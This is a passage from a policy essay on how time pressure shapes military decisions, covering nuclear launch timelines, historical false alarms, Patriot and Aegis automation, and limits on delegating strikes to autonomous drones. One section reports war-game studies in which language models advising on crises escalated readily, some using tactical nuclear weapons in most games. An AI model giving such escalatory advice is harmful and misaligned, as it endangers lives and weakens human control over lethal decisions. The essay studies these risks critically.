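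Defenders of late review can answer that it need not delay the attack. After the Situation Room meeting, Caine's deadline gave Trump more than 21 hours to think while the forces continued to prepare. With a fixed deadline, the staff know when they will have an answer and the president knows how long he can wait for news, but this works only for attacks planned in advance.

Some of the delay in Vietnam also came from policy rather than procedure. Johnson wanted to increase the pressure gradually and keep China out of the war, so he would have held back certain targets even if he had never seen a list. Leaders can set such a policy by limiting the areas and kinds of target, then letting commanders choose within those limits. This avoids most of the micromanagement, but the leader loses the chance to notice individual mistakes.

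Late review can also make staff less careful. They may let a doubtful target through because they expect the president to examine it, while the president assumes they have already checked it. To prevent this, the order could state what the president has reviewed and name the officer responsible for verifying the targets.

Bolton's complaint is strongest on the timing. If the *Washington Post* was right, the estimate of 150 casualties was available hours before Trump acted on it, so he could have rejected the plan that afternoon, before the crews got ready. Leaders should ask about expected deaths when they first see the options, and use the last hour to check whether the estimate has changed.

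## Deciding on nuclear retaliation within minutes

Trump had more than 21 hours after the Situation Room meeting on Iran, but if Russia fired nuclear missiles at the United States, he would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Officials and scholars have studied this decision for decades, and declassified records show what people did when their screens showed an attack. The records cover warning officers and advisers much better than presidents, because no president is known to have had to make that decision.

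The deadline comes from an option called launch under attack. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos whose positions Russia knows, so a president who wanted to use them after a large Russian launch might have to fire them before the warheads landed. American missile submarines hide at sea and could fire days later. A president who accepted the loss of the silos could therefore wait, as long as orders could still reach the submarines.

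### Where the minutes go

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated how long each step would take if Russia launched a land-based missile.

| Step | Minutes after launch | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 0–1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report how confident they are | 1–4 | 3 |
| Staff reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | 5 |
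| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | 1 |
| The president deliberates | 10–17 | 7 |
| The president chooses and proves identity | 17–17.5 | 0.5 |
| The Pentagon writes and sends the order | 17.5–20 | 2.5 |
| Crews check the order and start the launch | 20–22 | 2 |
| Missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 5 |

The first Russian warheads would land between minutes 27 and 30. By then the president would have heard from the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and from whichever advisers had joined the call. The president proves their identity by reading out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The order to the crews is about 150 characters long, according to Knight-Boyle in *All the King's Weapons*, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

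Other estimates of how long the president would have to think range from two minutes to ten. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten minutes, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. The estimates differ mostly in how long they assume the warning teams need and how quickly staff can find the president. Outsiders cannot check these figures because the timings from real exercises are secret.

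A president who decides quickly has less evidence. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, while ground radars track the missiles, and agreement between the two is the best protection against a fault in either. In Blair's timeline, the radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, so a president who decided at minute 11 might do so without the radar results.

A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, and Blair (2007) put the shortest flight times at 12. If the other steps took as long as in the table, the president would have no time to deliberate before the first American missile had to leave its silo at minute 15. Some steps can go faster. Knight-Boyle gives one minute for sending the order, and Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes briefings as short as 30 seconds. These shorter times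 would give the president about two minutes to deliberate. A 12-minute flight would leave no time for this unless staff reached the president sooner.

The silos are far inland, so a submarine missile might not destroy them at minute 15. But it could destroy Washington, killing the president or cutting the links to the forces. Bodyguards would also be moving the president to a bunker or an aircraft during these minutes, when secure communications are least reliable.

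Officers call pressuring the president to decide "jamming". General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that planners had built a process that pushed presidents towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair adds that everyone below the president also reacts according to checklists and expects an order to retaliate. In this process, waiting can look like a failure to decide, although the president is entitled to wait.

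### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, at four in the morning. Most of the time available had already passed, and no one had yet asked the president for anything. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom later called the experience "chilling" and said it made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

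Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. Test software simulating such an attack had got into the live display. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) report in *NORAD False Alarm*, a set of memos for President Jimmy Carter, that officers noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none. Command centres conferred by telephone and judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. By then or soon after, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

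Later sources describe a less orderly episode. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an attack was under way. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their aircraft. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, had told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, but he had a reason to reassure the president.

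On 3 June 1980, a failing computer chip that cost 46 cents put twos in place of zeros in NORAD's routine messages. At about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and seconds later 200. The duty controller there sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. According to NORAD's chronology, it reported "all clear" at 2:28, but officers at the Pentagon still opened a conference at 2:39, raised it to a more serious level at 2:49 and closed it at 2:57.

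That was 32 minutes after the first false reading, longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia. The officers had satellite and radar data that showed no attack, and according to a Senate inquiry, staff at all the command posts were convinced during the conference that the warning was false. They still worked through the procedure, and an aircraft meant to command forces in the Pacific took off.

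The fault returned three days later while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again and took 17 minutes to stand down.

One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, and later raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected no missiles. The story comes from a colleague's memoir. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) connects it with the November alarm, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits a call at three in the morning.

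Brzezinski asked for confirmation before he woke Carter, and this was the most useful thing anyone outside the warning centres did. But the wait used up time that Carter would have needed if the attack had been real. Brzezinski would have been the first to advise Carter, and he had already decided that the United States must retaliate.

In both years, human judgement stopped the process because people could compare the faulty computer's output with a second source of information that did not pass through it. Such a comparison doesn't guarantee a quick end, as the June alarms show, because the officers' checklists had no step for saying that they didn't believe the screen.

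### Yeltsin's briefcase in 1995

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian duty officer reported it as a ballistic missile. A Russian general quoted by the Nuclear Museum explained that a civilian rocket looks much like a nuclear one early in its flight. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

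Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, spoken to his defence minister and generals, and followed the rocket to the end of its flight. Western writers have called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares these accounts with much calmer Russian ones. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for him the next day. Russia was doing badly in the war in Chechnya, and the story reminded the world of its nuclear weapons.

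Nobody has established how long Yeltsin had to decide. One American author says he had a few minutes, while a Russian newspaper reported that the whole crisis lasted about half an hour. Podvig also writes that Russia's standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating, and that its system was not designed to respond to a single missile. If he is right, this procedure did more to prevent a nuclear launch than Yeltsin's judgement did. The case is therefore poor evidence of whether leaders act wisely or rashly under pressure.

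All five of these alarms ended harmlessly, but that is weak evidence that the risk of a launch was low. If one had led to nuclear war, probably no archive and few historians would have survived to record it. Five is also a small sample. If each alarm had carried a 45 per cent chance of a launch, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance of all five ending peacefully. Nobody thinks the risk was that high, but the record alone cannot rule it out.

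The alarms also came at fairly favourable times. The Soviet Union had not yet invaded Afghanistan in November 1979, and no unrelated missile test confused the radars during any of the American alarms. Officers who expected an attack, or who saw a real Soviet test on another screen, might have interpreted the same numbers differently. Since none of the American alarms reached a president, they provide no evidence about how well a president would have judged them. Blair reports that warning officers have since notified presidents of ambiguous launches several times, but the details are not public.

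### Where AI could enter

The military could use AI before missiles are launched, while officers assess the warning, or when planners prepare options. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then led U.S. Strategic Command, said that AI should support nuclear decisions but never make them. The public does not know how much of the warning system already uses AI.

A president has the most time to decide when warning comes before a launch. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress ordered, recommends better detection of signs that an enemy is preparing to strike. Software that searches satellite images for missile trucks leaving their garages might give the president hours instead of minutes. But such preparations are ambiguous, and an enemy that notices the American response may speed them up.

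Software that classifies launches would also raise false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 low-level conferences a year about possible missile events. A classifier that wrongly labelled one in 10,000 of these events as an attack would raise a false alarm about every six years.

AI could shorten the three minutes officers spend assessing an apparent attack. Cutting this to one minute would give the president nine minutes instead of seven. But AI could also remove the check that worked in 1979. If a model combined satellite and radar data into one confidence score, officers would no longer have two separate readings to compare, and calling NORAD would not help if the people there could not explain the score either. The extra time would help only if the raw readings still reached someone who could understand them.

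The president's briefcase holds a set of prepared strikes, which planners simplified after Carter complained that the original set was too complicated. Strategic Command can draft a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly during a crisis, but lawyers in several offices still have to review it. AI could speed up the drafting and produce more options, but a president with seven minutes could spend 105 seconds on each of four options and only 35 on each of twelve. If the software ranked the options, the president would probably look hardest at the first, so their order could matter as much as their contents. The list should also include the option to wait.

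### Language models in simulated crises

*Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 study led by Max Lamparth at Stanford University, is the best comparison of language models with human experts. In its war game, 214 national-security experts worked in teams to advise an American president during a crisis with China. The researchers gave the same scenario and choices to OpenAI models, which simulated the teams.

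The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The simulated discussions also had unrealistically little disagreement. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the result. A leader who used such a system to hear a range of opinions could find that they were all much the same.

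Newer models have also escalated readily. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of nuclear-armed states against one another. In about 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. OpenAI's model was restrained in open-ended games but much more willing to escalate when the game had a deadline, which is worrying because leaders would have only minutes to decide on nuclear retaliation.

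Payne had no human players for comparison, and people also escalate in war games, where nobody can die. The experts in Lamparth's study faced a conventional crisis, not a warning of incoming missiles, and the models he tested are now out of date. Neither study shows what a model would advise in a real alarm, or that the experts' choices were right. They do show that the advice can depend on the model and the framing, so a military command would have to test a model under the conditions of a missile warning, including a false one, before using it.

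### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had said this together. The statement is one sentence long, is not legally binding, and has no means of verification.

In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress adopted a related policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement that people take positive action to carry out a president's decision. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution calling for human control and oversight where AI is part of nuclear command systems. The United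 States and Russia voted against it.

These promises rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, which hardly anyone in the American or Chinese government has publicly proposed. They do much less to prevent a machine from persuading a person to launch. Suppose a president sees a screen reading "attack confirmed, 97 per cent", with one option highlighted, and reads out the code 30 seconds later. This would count as human control under the US-Chinese statement. But if the software had mistaken a research rocket for an attack, the president would have had no way to find out, and automation bias would have made them unlikely to question the warning.

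American policy under Biden partly closed this gap. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and the briefing. But an officer who passed on a machine's assessment without understanding it could count as the human in that loop.

A stronger commitment would specify what the president must be shown. It could require separate readings from two kinds of sensor, not combined by a single AI system, a briefer who says which conclusions came from software, and a list of options that always includes waiting. Other governments could not verify any of this from outside, but each government could test itself by including false alarms in its exercises and recording how many its leaders and officers rejected.

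### One person's authority

American policy has left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president since 1948. The president may ask for advice but needs no one's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule a launch order. A meaningful review requires power, time, information and understanding. A president in this position has more power than anyone else in the world but may lack the other three.

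Supporters of sole authority argue that it keeps nuclear weapons under an elected civilian and lets the country respond before an attack destroys its forces or its command system. Chambers and colleagues think the ability to launch promptly helps deter an attack, and advise keeping it. Requiring a second person's consent would give staff another person to reach within minutes. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents, key advisers often failed to join the call in time, and sometimes none of them did. If the law required the defence secretary's consent, an enemy could prevent retaliation by attacking when the secretary was out of reach.

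That argument applies to retaliation, but the president has the same authority to order a first strike, when no missiles are on their way and there may be days to decide. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received such an order without warning would ask questions and would refuse an illegal one. Blair finds this unconvincing, because the Pentagon normally sends the order straight to the launch crews, and an attempt by Strategic Command to stop it would almost certainly come too late. A few crews could not prevent the launch by refusing either, since two of the five crews in a missile squadron are enough to launch.

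One proposal would require the defence secretary to confirm that a first-use order came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Confirmation would also protect against forged orders, a growing danger as cyberattacks and synthetic voices improve. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict first use in other ways. Blair warned that a strict requirement for congressional approval could constrain a president if a country such as North Korea were clearly about to strike. This is a reason to make an exception for imminent attacks, but the president would then have to judge what counts as imminent, perhaps from an AI-assisted warning. When there is no such warning, the case for involving a second person in a first-strike decision is much stronger than the case against.

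Giving the president more time to decide on retaliation would help more than requiring more people to approve it. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the option of absorbing an attack and retaliating with the surviving forces. This would reduce the danger of launching on a false alarm, but risk losing the silo missiles. A president can already choose this option and tell the planners before a crisis. Barack Obama directed the Pentagon to rely less on launching on warning and to find ways to increase decision time. According to Blair, exercises after that directive still pressed the president to decide in six minutes or less.

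## Approving in advance what happens too fast to review

A president who is warned of a nuclear attack might have a few minutes to decide what to do. A warship's crew who detect an anti-ship missile 25 kilometres away have about 80 seconds before it hits if it flies just below the speed of sound, and less than 30 if it flies three times as fast. Ministers cannot take part in decisions that short, so political leaders can control such engagements only through what they approved beforehand, including what a system may attack, where it may do so and who may switch it on.

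### The automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot

Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. The navy developed it because its older weapons could not deal with many anti-ship missiles arriving at nearly the same time, as Rear Admiral Tom Druggan recalled in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*. Crews control it through "doctrine statements", rules for how the computer treats an object with a given speed, height or course.

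Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four modes in his book *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, people direct each stage of an engagement. Semi-automatic mode and the more automated Auto SM do more of the preparation, but a person still decides whether to fire. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that matches its doctrine statements unless the crew stops it with a switch. The crew members are then "on the loop", and most of their control lies in how they wrote the doctrine statements.

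Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises an engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where it can more easily mistake one object for another.

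Hawley, an army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the operator's veto provides less control than it appears to. In automatic mode, a person has few chances to influence an engagement, and people are bad at watching a screen when nothing is happening. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He still supports automatic fire against large numbers of ballistic missiles, because operators could not keep up if they had to approve each shot.

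### The Tornado over Kuwait

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

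Most of the causes were in place before the Tornado took off. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a Tornado descending to land could match them. The army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had taught them little about false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked a full picture of the air traffic. One set of identification codes had not been loaded, and the aircraft's identification system had probably lost power without warning its crew.

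The soldiers were also newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal, which drew on a US Central Command report. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a real missile would have hit them while they waited, and they had no good way to tell whether the track was a missile or an aircraft.

A defence minister could have done more about this a month earlier than anyone could in that minute. She could have asked, without understanding radar, which missiles Iraq had and which friendly aircraft would meet the computer's criteria for a missile. The British inquiry board considered those criteria far too broad for Iraq, and a specialist could have reached the same conclusion before the war.

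A precaution taken after this accident contributed to the next one. Commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before they fired. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired a missile that destroyed an American F-18 fighter.

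The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from engaging anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain that permission. Iraq happened to fire no more of them at the units, so the new rule was never tested against one.

### Interceptors in orbit

The United States plans to put missile interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, its proposed national missile shield. They would destroy a long-range missile while its engines are still burning, a period of about three minutes if it uses solid fuel. The following invented budget assumes that an interceptor averages four kilometres a second.

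| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Detect the launch and work out the missile's path | 45 |
| Choose an interceptor and send the command | 15 |
| Fly 480 kilometres to the missile | 120 |
| Total | 180 |

This leaves no time for a president to approve each interception. In Blair's timeline for a nuclear attack, staff need five minutes just to get the president and advisers on the line, and the missile's engines would have stopped by then. Even if the president were already listening and needed only 60 seconds to decide, the interceptor would have only 60 seconds to fly and could cover 240 kilometres. Halving the range cuts the area that each interceptor can protect to a quarter, so the country would need about four times as many in orbit. If ten missiles were launched together, the president would have six seconds to decide on each.

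The president could instead approve a rule, which would have to state the launch areas, the types of missile and the level of alert at which the system may fire. If the rule covered any large launch from a hostile country, the system could destroy a satellite or kill astronauts, since a civilian rocket can be mistaken for a missile, as a Norwegian one was in 1995. Keeping the interceptors switched off until the president arms them in a crisis would reduce this risk, and the president might have hours to decide, but the country would have no protection from a surprise attack.

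### Nuclear authority and the death of a leader

American presidents have also delegated the use of nuclear weapons. According to declassified records published by the National Security Archive, Dwight Eisenhower gave commanders authority in 1956 to fire nuclear air-defence weapons at attacking bombers. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorisation that let some senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to obtain the president's decision. His staff took until 1959 to finish the detailed instructions, partly because Eisenhower worried that a commander might act too readily.

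Advance authority to use nuclear weapons was dangerous because it applied whenever the president could not be reached, whether he was dead or a telephone line had failed. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a commander facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war if communications failed. Other instructions, for the death or disappearance of the president, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Lyndon Johnson changed them in October 1968 to allow a limited response, and to require a conventional response to a conventional attack.

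Israel's killing of Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026 tested a non-nuclear form of this kind of authority in Iran. Since the 2000s the Revolutionary Guard had organised itself for "mosaic defence", in which provincial commands can keep fighting if they lose contact with Tehran. Within hours of the first strikes, and despite Khamenei's death, Iran fired missiles at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases.

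Iran's use of advance instructions may have made its retaliation harder to direct. After an attack on Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera on 1 March that the attack had not been Iran's choice. He said that military units were isolated and acting on general instructions given in advance. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries and announced that the interim leadership had told the forces to stop attacking them unless an attack on Iran came from their territory. Attacks on Gulf states continued.

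These statements are weak evidence that the units acted alone, because a government that had ordered an attack on a mediator would have reason to blame its local commanders. The continued attacks could mean that the new order failed to reach the units, that commanders ignored it, or that it gave them wide discretion. The dates on the units' orders and target lists would help settle this. If Araghchi was telling the truth, the general instructions kept the forces fighting but did not stop them from attacking a country whose help Iran needed. An instruction meant to outlast a leader should therefore name the countries that are off limits and specify who can end it.

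### Cyber operations and automated self-defence

Delegation has gone further in cyberspace, partly because an opening in an enemy's network can close within hours. Barack Obama's 2012 directive required presidential approval for cyber operations likely to have serious consequences. Donald Trump replaced it in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which let him delegate defined operations to the defence secretary. The text is classified, so outsiders cannot see its limits.

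A leader may also not know what subordinates do with this authority. The *New York Times* reported in June 2019 that the United States was placing hostile code in Russia's electricity grid, and that two officials believed Trump had not been told about it in any detail. Trump called the story untrue. If the officials were right, he had delegated the power to take a step that Russia could have read as preparation for war, and he received no routine report about it.

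So far, people have made these decisions. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) considers what could happen if software made them. At the time, most cyber defences blocked an intrusion or disconnected the network. A system that struck back would first have to judge whether the intrusion amounted to an armed attack, then choose a necessary and proportionate response. It could also hit the wrong country, because an attacker can route an operation through a third state's power stations or hospitals to provoke a response against them.

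Deeks and her colleagues warn that two states with such systems could be in an armed conflict without either immediately knowing it. They say unmanned aircraft and submarines could also cause this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks 2018) recounts a hypothetical case on the Estonian-Russian border, where each side's patrol has an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle, and the Russian robot reacts to the shots. The Russian patrol might have seen him fall, but a rule that mentions only gunfire doesn't account for that.

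Erskine and Miller say that a state that automates self-defence in this way could in effect delegate the start of a war to a machine. They think international regulators have missed the problem, because talks on military AI concentrate on weapons used after a war has begun. However, a 2024 document endorsed by 61 states at a summit in Seoul listed escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI.

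A leader may not even have the legal power to delegate in this way. Deeks's *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024) advises states to check their own law before deploying the systems. The answer will differ between countries. In Israel, for instance, letting software launch a counter-attack would be hard to reconcile with the rule that ministers decide on war collectively. Deeks also urges Congress to legislate for strong oversight, according to Practice Source's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*.

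No war is known to have begun because fast algorithms reacted to one another, but this has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. A futures exchange in Chicago then halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchange could impose this pause on every trader at once. No one can do the same to two hostile armed forces, so each government must build a pause into its own systems.

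The simplest political limit is to let automated systems destroy incoming weapons but not attack whoever launched them. If Aegis shoots down an apparent missile that turns out to be a malfunctioning target drone, the two governments will have to discuss the mistake, but automatically bombing the airfield the drone came from could start a war. The military disadvantage of this limit is that the launcher can fire again while people decide how to respond.

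### Midnight Hammer and the scripted strike

Burak Oktenli's commentary for RUSI argues that militaries should make the important judgements before an operation, at a point that others can inspect. His model is Operation Midnight Hammer, the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven B-2 bombers flew from Missouri, and in about 25 minutes American forces dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan from a submarine. Planners had worked out the sites, the weapon and the number of bombs over years, with the help of repeated test drops, so the pilots did not choose any of these.

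Oktenli distinguishes this scripted strike from true delegation, in which a commander on the spot receives discretion within limits set in advance. In both, he writes, people exercise their judgement before the operation. The difference matters for political approval because a president can examine each target in a scripted strike but only the limits of a delegation. Midnight Hammer's success is therefore weak evidence of how well a delegation to Patriot or to a drone would work.

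One objection is that a few large sites watched for years are easy to strike accurately. Oktenli accepts that this explains part of the difference from the first day of Epic Fury, but replies that the school at Minab wasn't hard to find. He thinks the strike there went wrong because no step required anyone to check whether the old data was still correct. This is a good reply, since staff could have checked the site as they checked Fordow.

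Midnight Hammer does not prove that its structure prevented errors. Staff were watching so few sites so closely that they would probably have noticed a change even without a rule requiring them to check. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was also a scripted strike. Planners chose the building, weapon and coordinates beforehand, and several offices reviewed them. Planning early gave the reviewers time, but they consulted the same outdated databases.

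Critics also object that most combat can't be scripted. Oktenli agrees, and asks only that, however fast the fighting, there should be a point, open to inspection, at which someone exercised authority and validated the data. If a launcher appears at midnight, staff have no earlier image to validate, but they can test the rule, for example by measuring how often the software mistakes local lorries for launchers. Army specialists could have inspected Patriot's 2003 criteria at any time, but nobody with the power to change them had compared them with Iraq's actual missiles.

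### A five-second minimum

Another proposal would guarantee the operator at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. It comes from *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, and would cover attacks on people and on "platforms" such as ships and vehicles.

ARI bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not gain even minimal awareness of their situation. Their understanding improved up to about seven seconds and then levelled off. ARI also cites research on combat identification, which became much less effective when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds. That finding supports an upper limit only loosely, because it concerns outdated positions and not the time people need to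 think.

The comparison with driving has a similar weakness. A driver can see the road and mostly needs to brake or steer, but an officer may need to find out whether an intercepted signal came from the boat in the picture, which could take a telephone call. In the aircraft-recognition survey described earlier, respondents had seven or ten seconds, and many still followed bad advice. Five seconds may be enough to notice an obvious mistake, such as targeting a building with a red cross on its roof, but it is rarely enough to check the evidence.

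The Tornado case doesn't support a five-second minimum either. ARI's claim that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact is almost certainly wrong. The Ministry of Defence says the soldiers had about a minute to decide, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, says three minutes passed between the aircraft's classification and its destruction. FlightGlobal puts the aircraft 25 kilometres away, and an interceptor would need to average 2.5 kilometres a second to cover that in ten seconds, which is faster than Patriot flies. The soldiers had about 12 times the proposed minimum and still fired. ARI itself says the case does not prove that five seconds would have prevented the accident.

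ARI would exempt systems that stop munitions already in flight, such as Trophy, which protects tanks from rockets. This makes sense because a missile at three times the speed of sound covers about five kilometres in five seconds. A lorry at 50 kilometres an hour moves only 70 metres in that time, so an attacker would seldom lose the target by waiting. But ARI concedes that an enemy whose machines don't wait would gain an advantage in fights between armed vehicles or ships. It would therefore let commanders waive the rule for operational need. Without a time limit, a commander could waive the rule at the start of a war and never restore it.

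The rule would also have to require five seconds per target. Otherwise, an operator shown 20 recommendations together could approve them all after five seconds, having spent a quarter of a second on each. With five seconds per target, one person could handle 720 recommendations an hour, and the US Army's goal of 1,000 would require a second operator. Adding one operator is a small burden, so the rule is worth having, but it would do little to slow a large campaign.

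### A delegation with limits

The hypothetical order against missile launchers described earlier requires some approval in advance, because a launcher can fire and leave within minutes. In this example, the defence minister lets the air force use drones that find and attack launchers without further approval. The table compares a version of the order she could defend with a vaguer one.

| Limit | Bounded wording | Vague wording |
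|---|---|---|
| Target class | Two named models of launcher, with the launch tube raised | Missile-related vehicles |
| Map | Two marked areas, excluding everything within 1 km of a village | The border region |
| Hours | 23:00 to 04:00, during the curfew | At night |
| Engagements | 12 in total, with a pause after every three | As many as necessary |
| Civilian limit | No more than two expected deaths per attack and ten overall | Minimise civilian harm |
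| Expiry | 04:00 on the third night, or at once on a ceasefire | Until further notice |
| Who may widen it | The defence minister, in writing | The commander, as needed |

"Missile-related vehicles" could include a civilian fuel tanker that supplied the brigade last month. The raised tube matters because it shows that the launcher is about to fire, which is the reason for acting without a minister. The map has to be just as exact. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone relied on a human-drawn map when it picked its own target. Whoever draws such a map makes a large part of the decision, and if the approval covers "the border region", that person might include a town of 50,000 people.

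If attacks are approved for "at night", they can take place at five in the afternoon in December, when it is dark and people are driving home from work. Limiting approval to curfew hours lets planners assume that few civilians will be on the roads, provided that someone confirms the curfew is still in force.

The cap on engagements limits the damage from an undetected fault. If the software picks a wrong vehicle in one attack out of 20, there is a 46 per cent chance of at least one mistake in 12 attacks. The minister may find that risk hard to accept, but she can consider it before she signs. With no cap, 200 attacks would produce ten mistakes on average. After every three attacks there is a pause, when an officer checks what the drones have hit and can stop them before the next attack. But the cap may let a 13th launcher escape and fire on a city, so the minister should be reachable to approve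 another 12 attacks once she has seen the results.

An instruction to minimise harm sets no numerical limit, and a limit per attack is not enough by itself. Twelve attacks with two expected deaths each would add up to 24, so the operation would have to stop under the overall limit of ten before all twelve attacks took place. The drones can't estimate expected deaths, so staff have to do it beforehand for each area and hour, then subtract the estimates from the overall limit as the attacks take place.

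An authority to attack "until further notice" can outlast the ceasefire, the minister and even the government. If the authority has a fixed expiry, the drones lose permission to attack at that time, even if the minister has died or the link to her office has failed. Another article by Oktenli, published by the Modern War Institute, proposes a control of this kind, in which a separate mechanism outside the AI blocks a high-stakes action unless it finds valid authority. Blocking by default is right for an attack drone but could be fatal for a ship under missile attack, so a purely defensive system may need permission to fire by default, limited to incoming weapons.

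The last line protects all the others. A commander who may adjust the limits "as needed" can add a kilometre on the first night and a new type of vehicle on the second, each time for a sensible reason. Commanders should be able to narrow the limits but not widen them. A change to the software's settings should count as widening if it makes more vehicles qualify as targets. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, recommend a continuous archive of what a system did and what its operators entered. The air force could compare such a record with the signed limits every morning.

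The minister can test the wording before she signs it. She could show the squadron commander, the lawyer and the engineer who maintains the software a photograph of a lorry, with a place and a time, and ask each separately whether the drones may attack it. If their answers differ, the limits are still too vague.

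## Stopping or limiting an attack after the order

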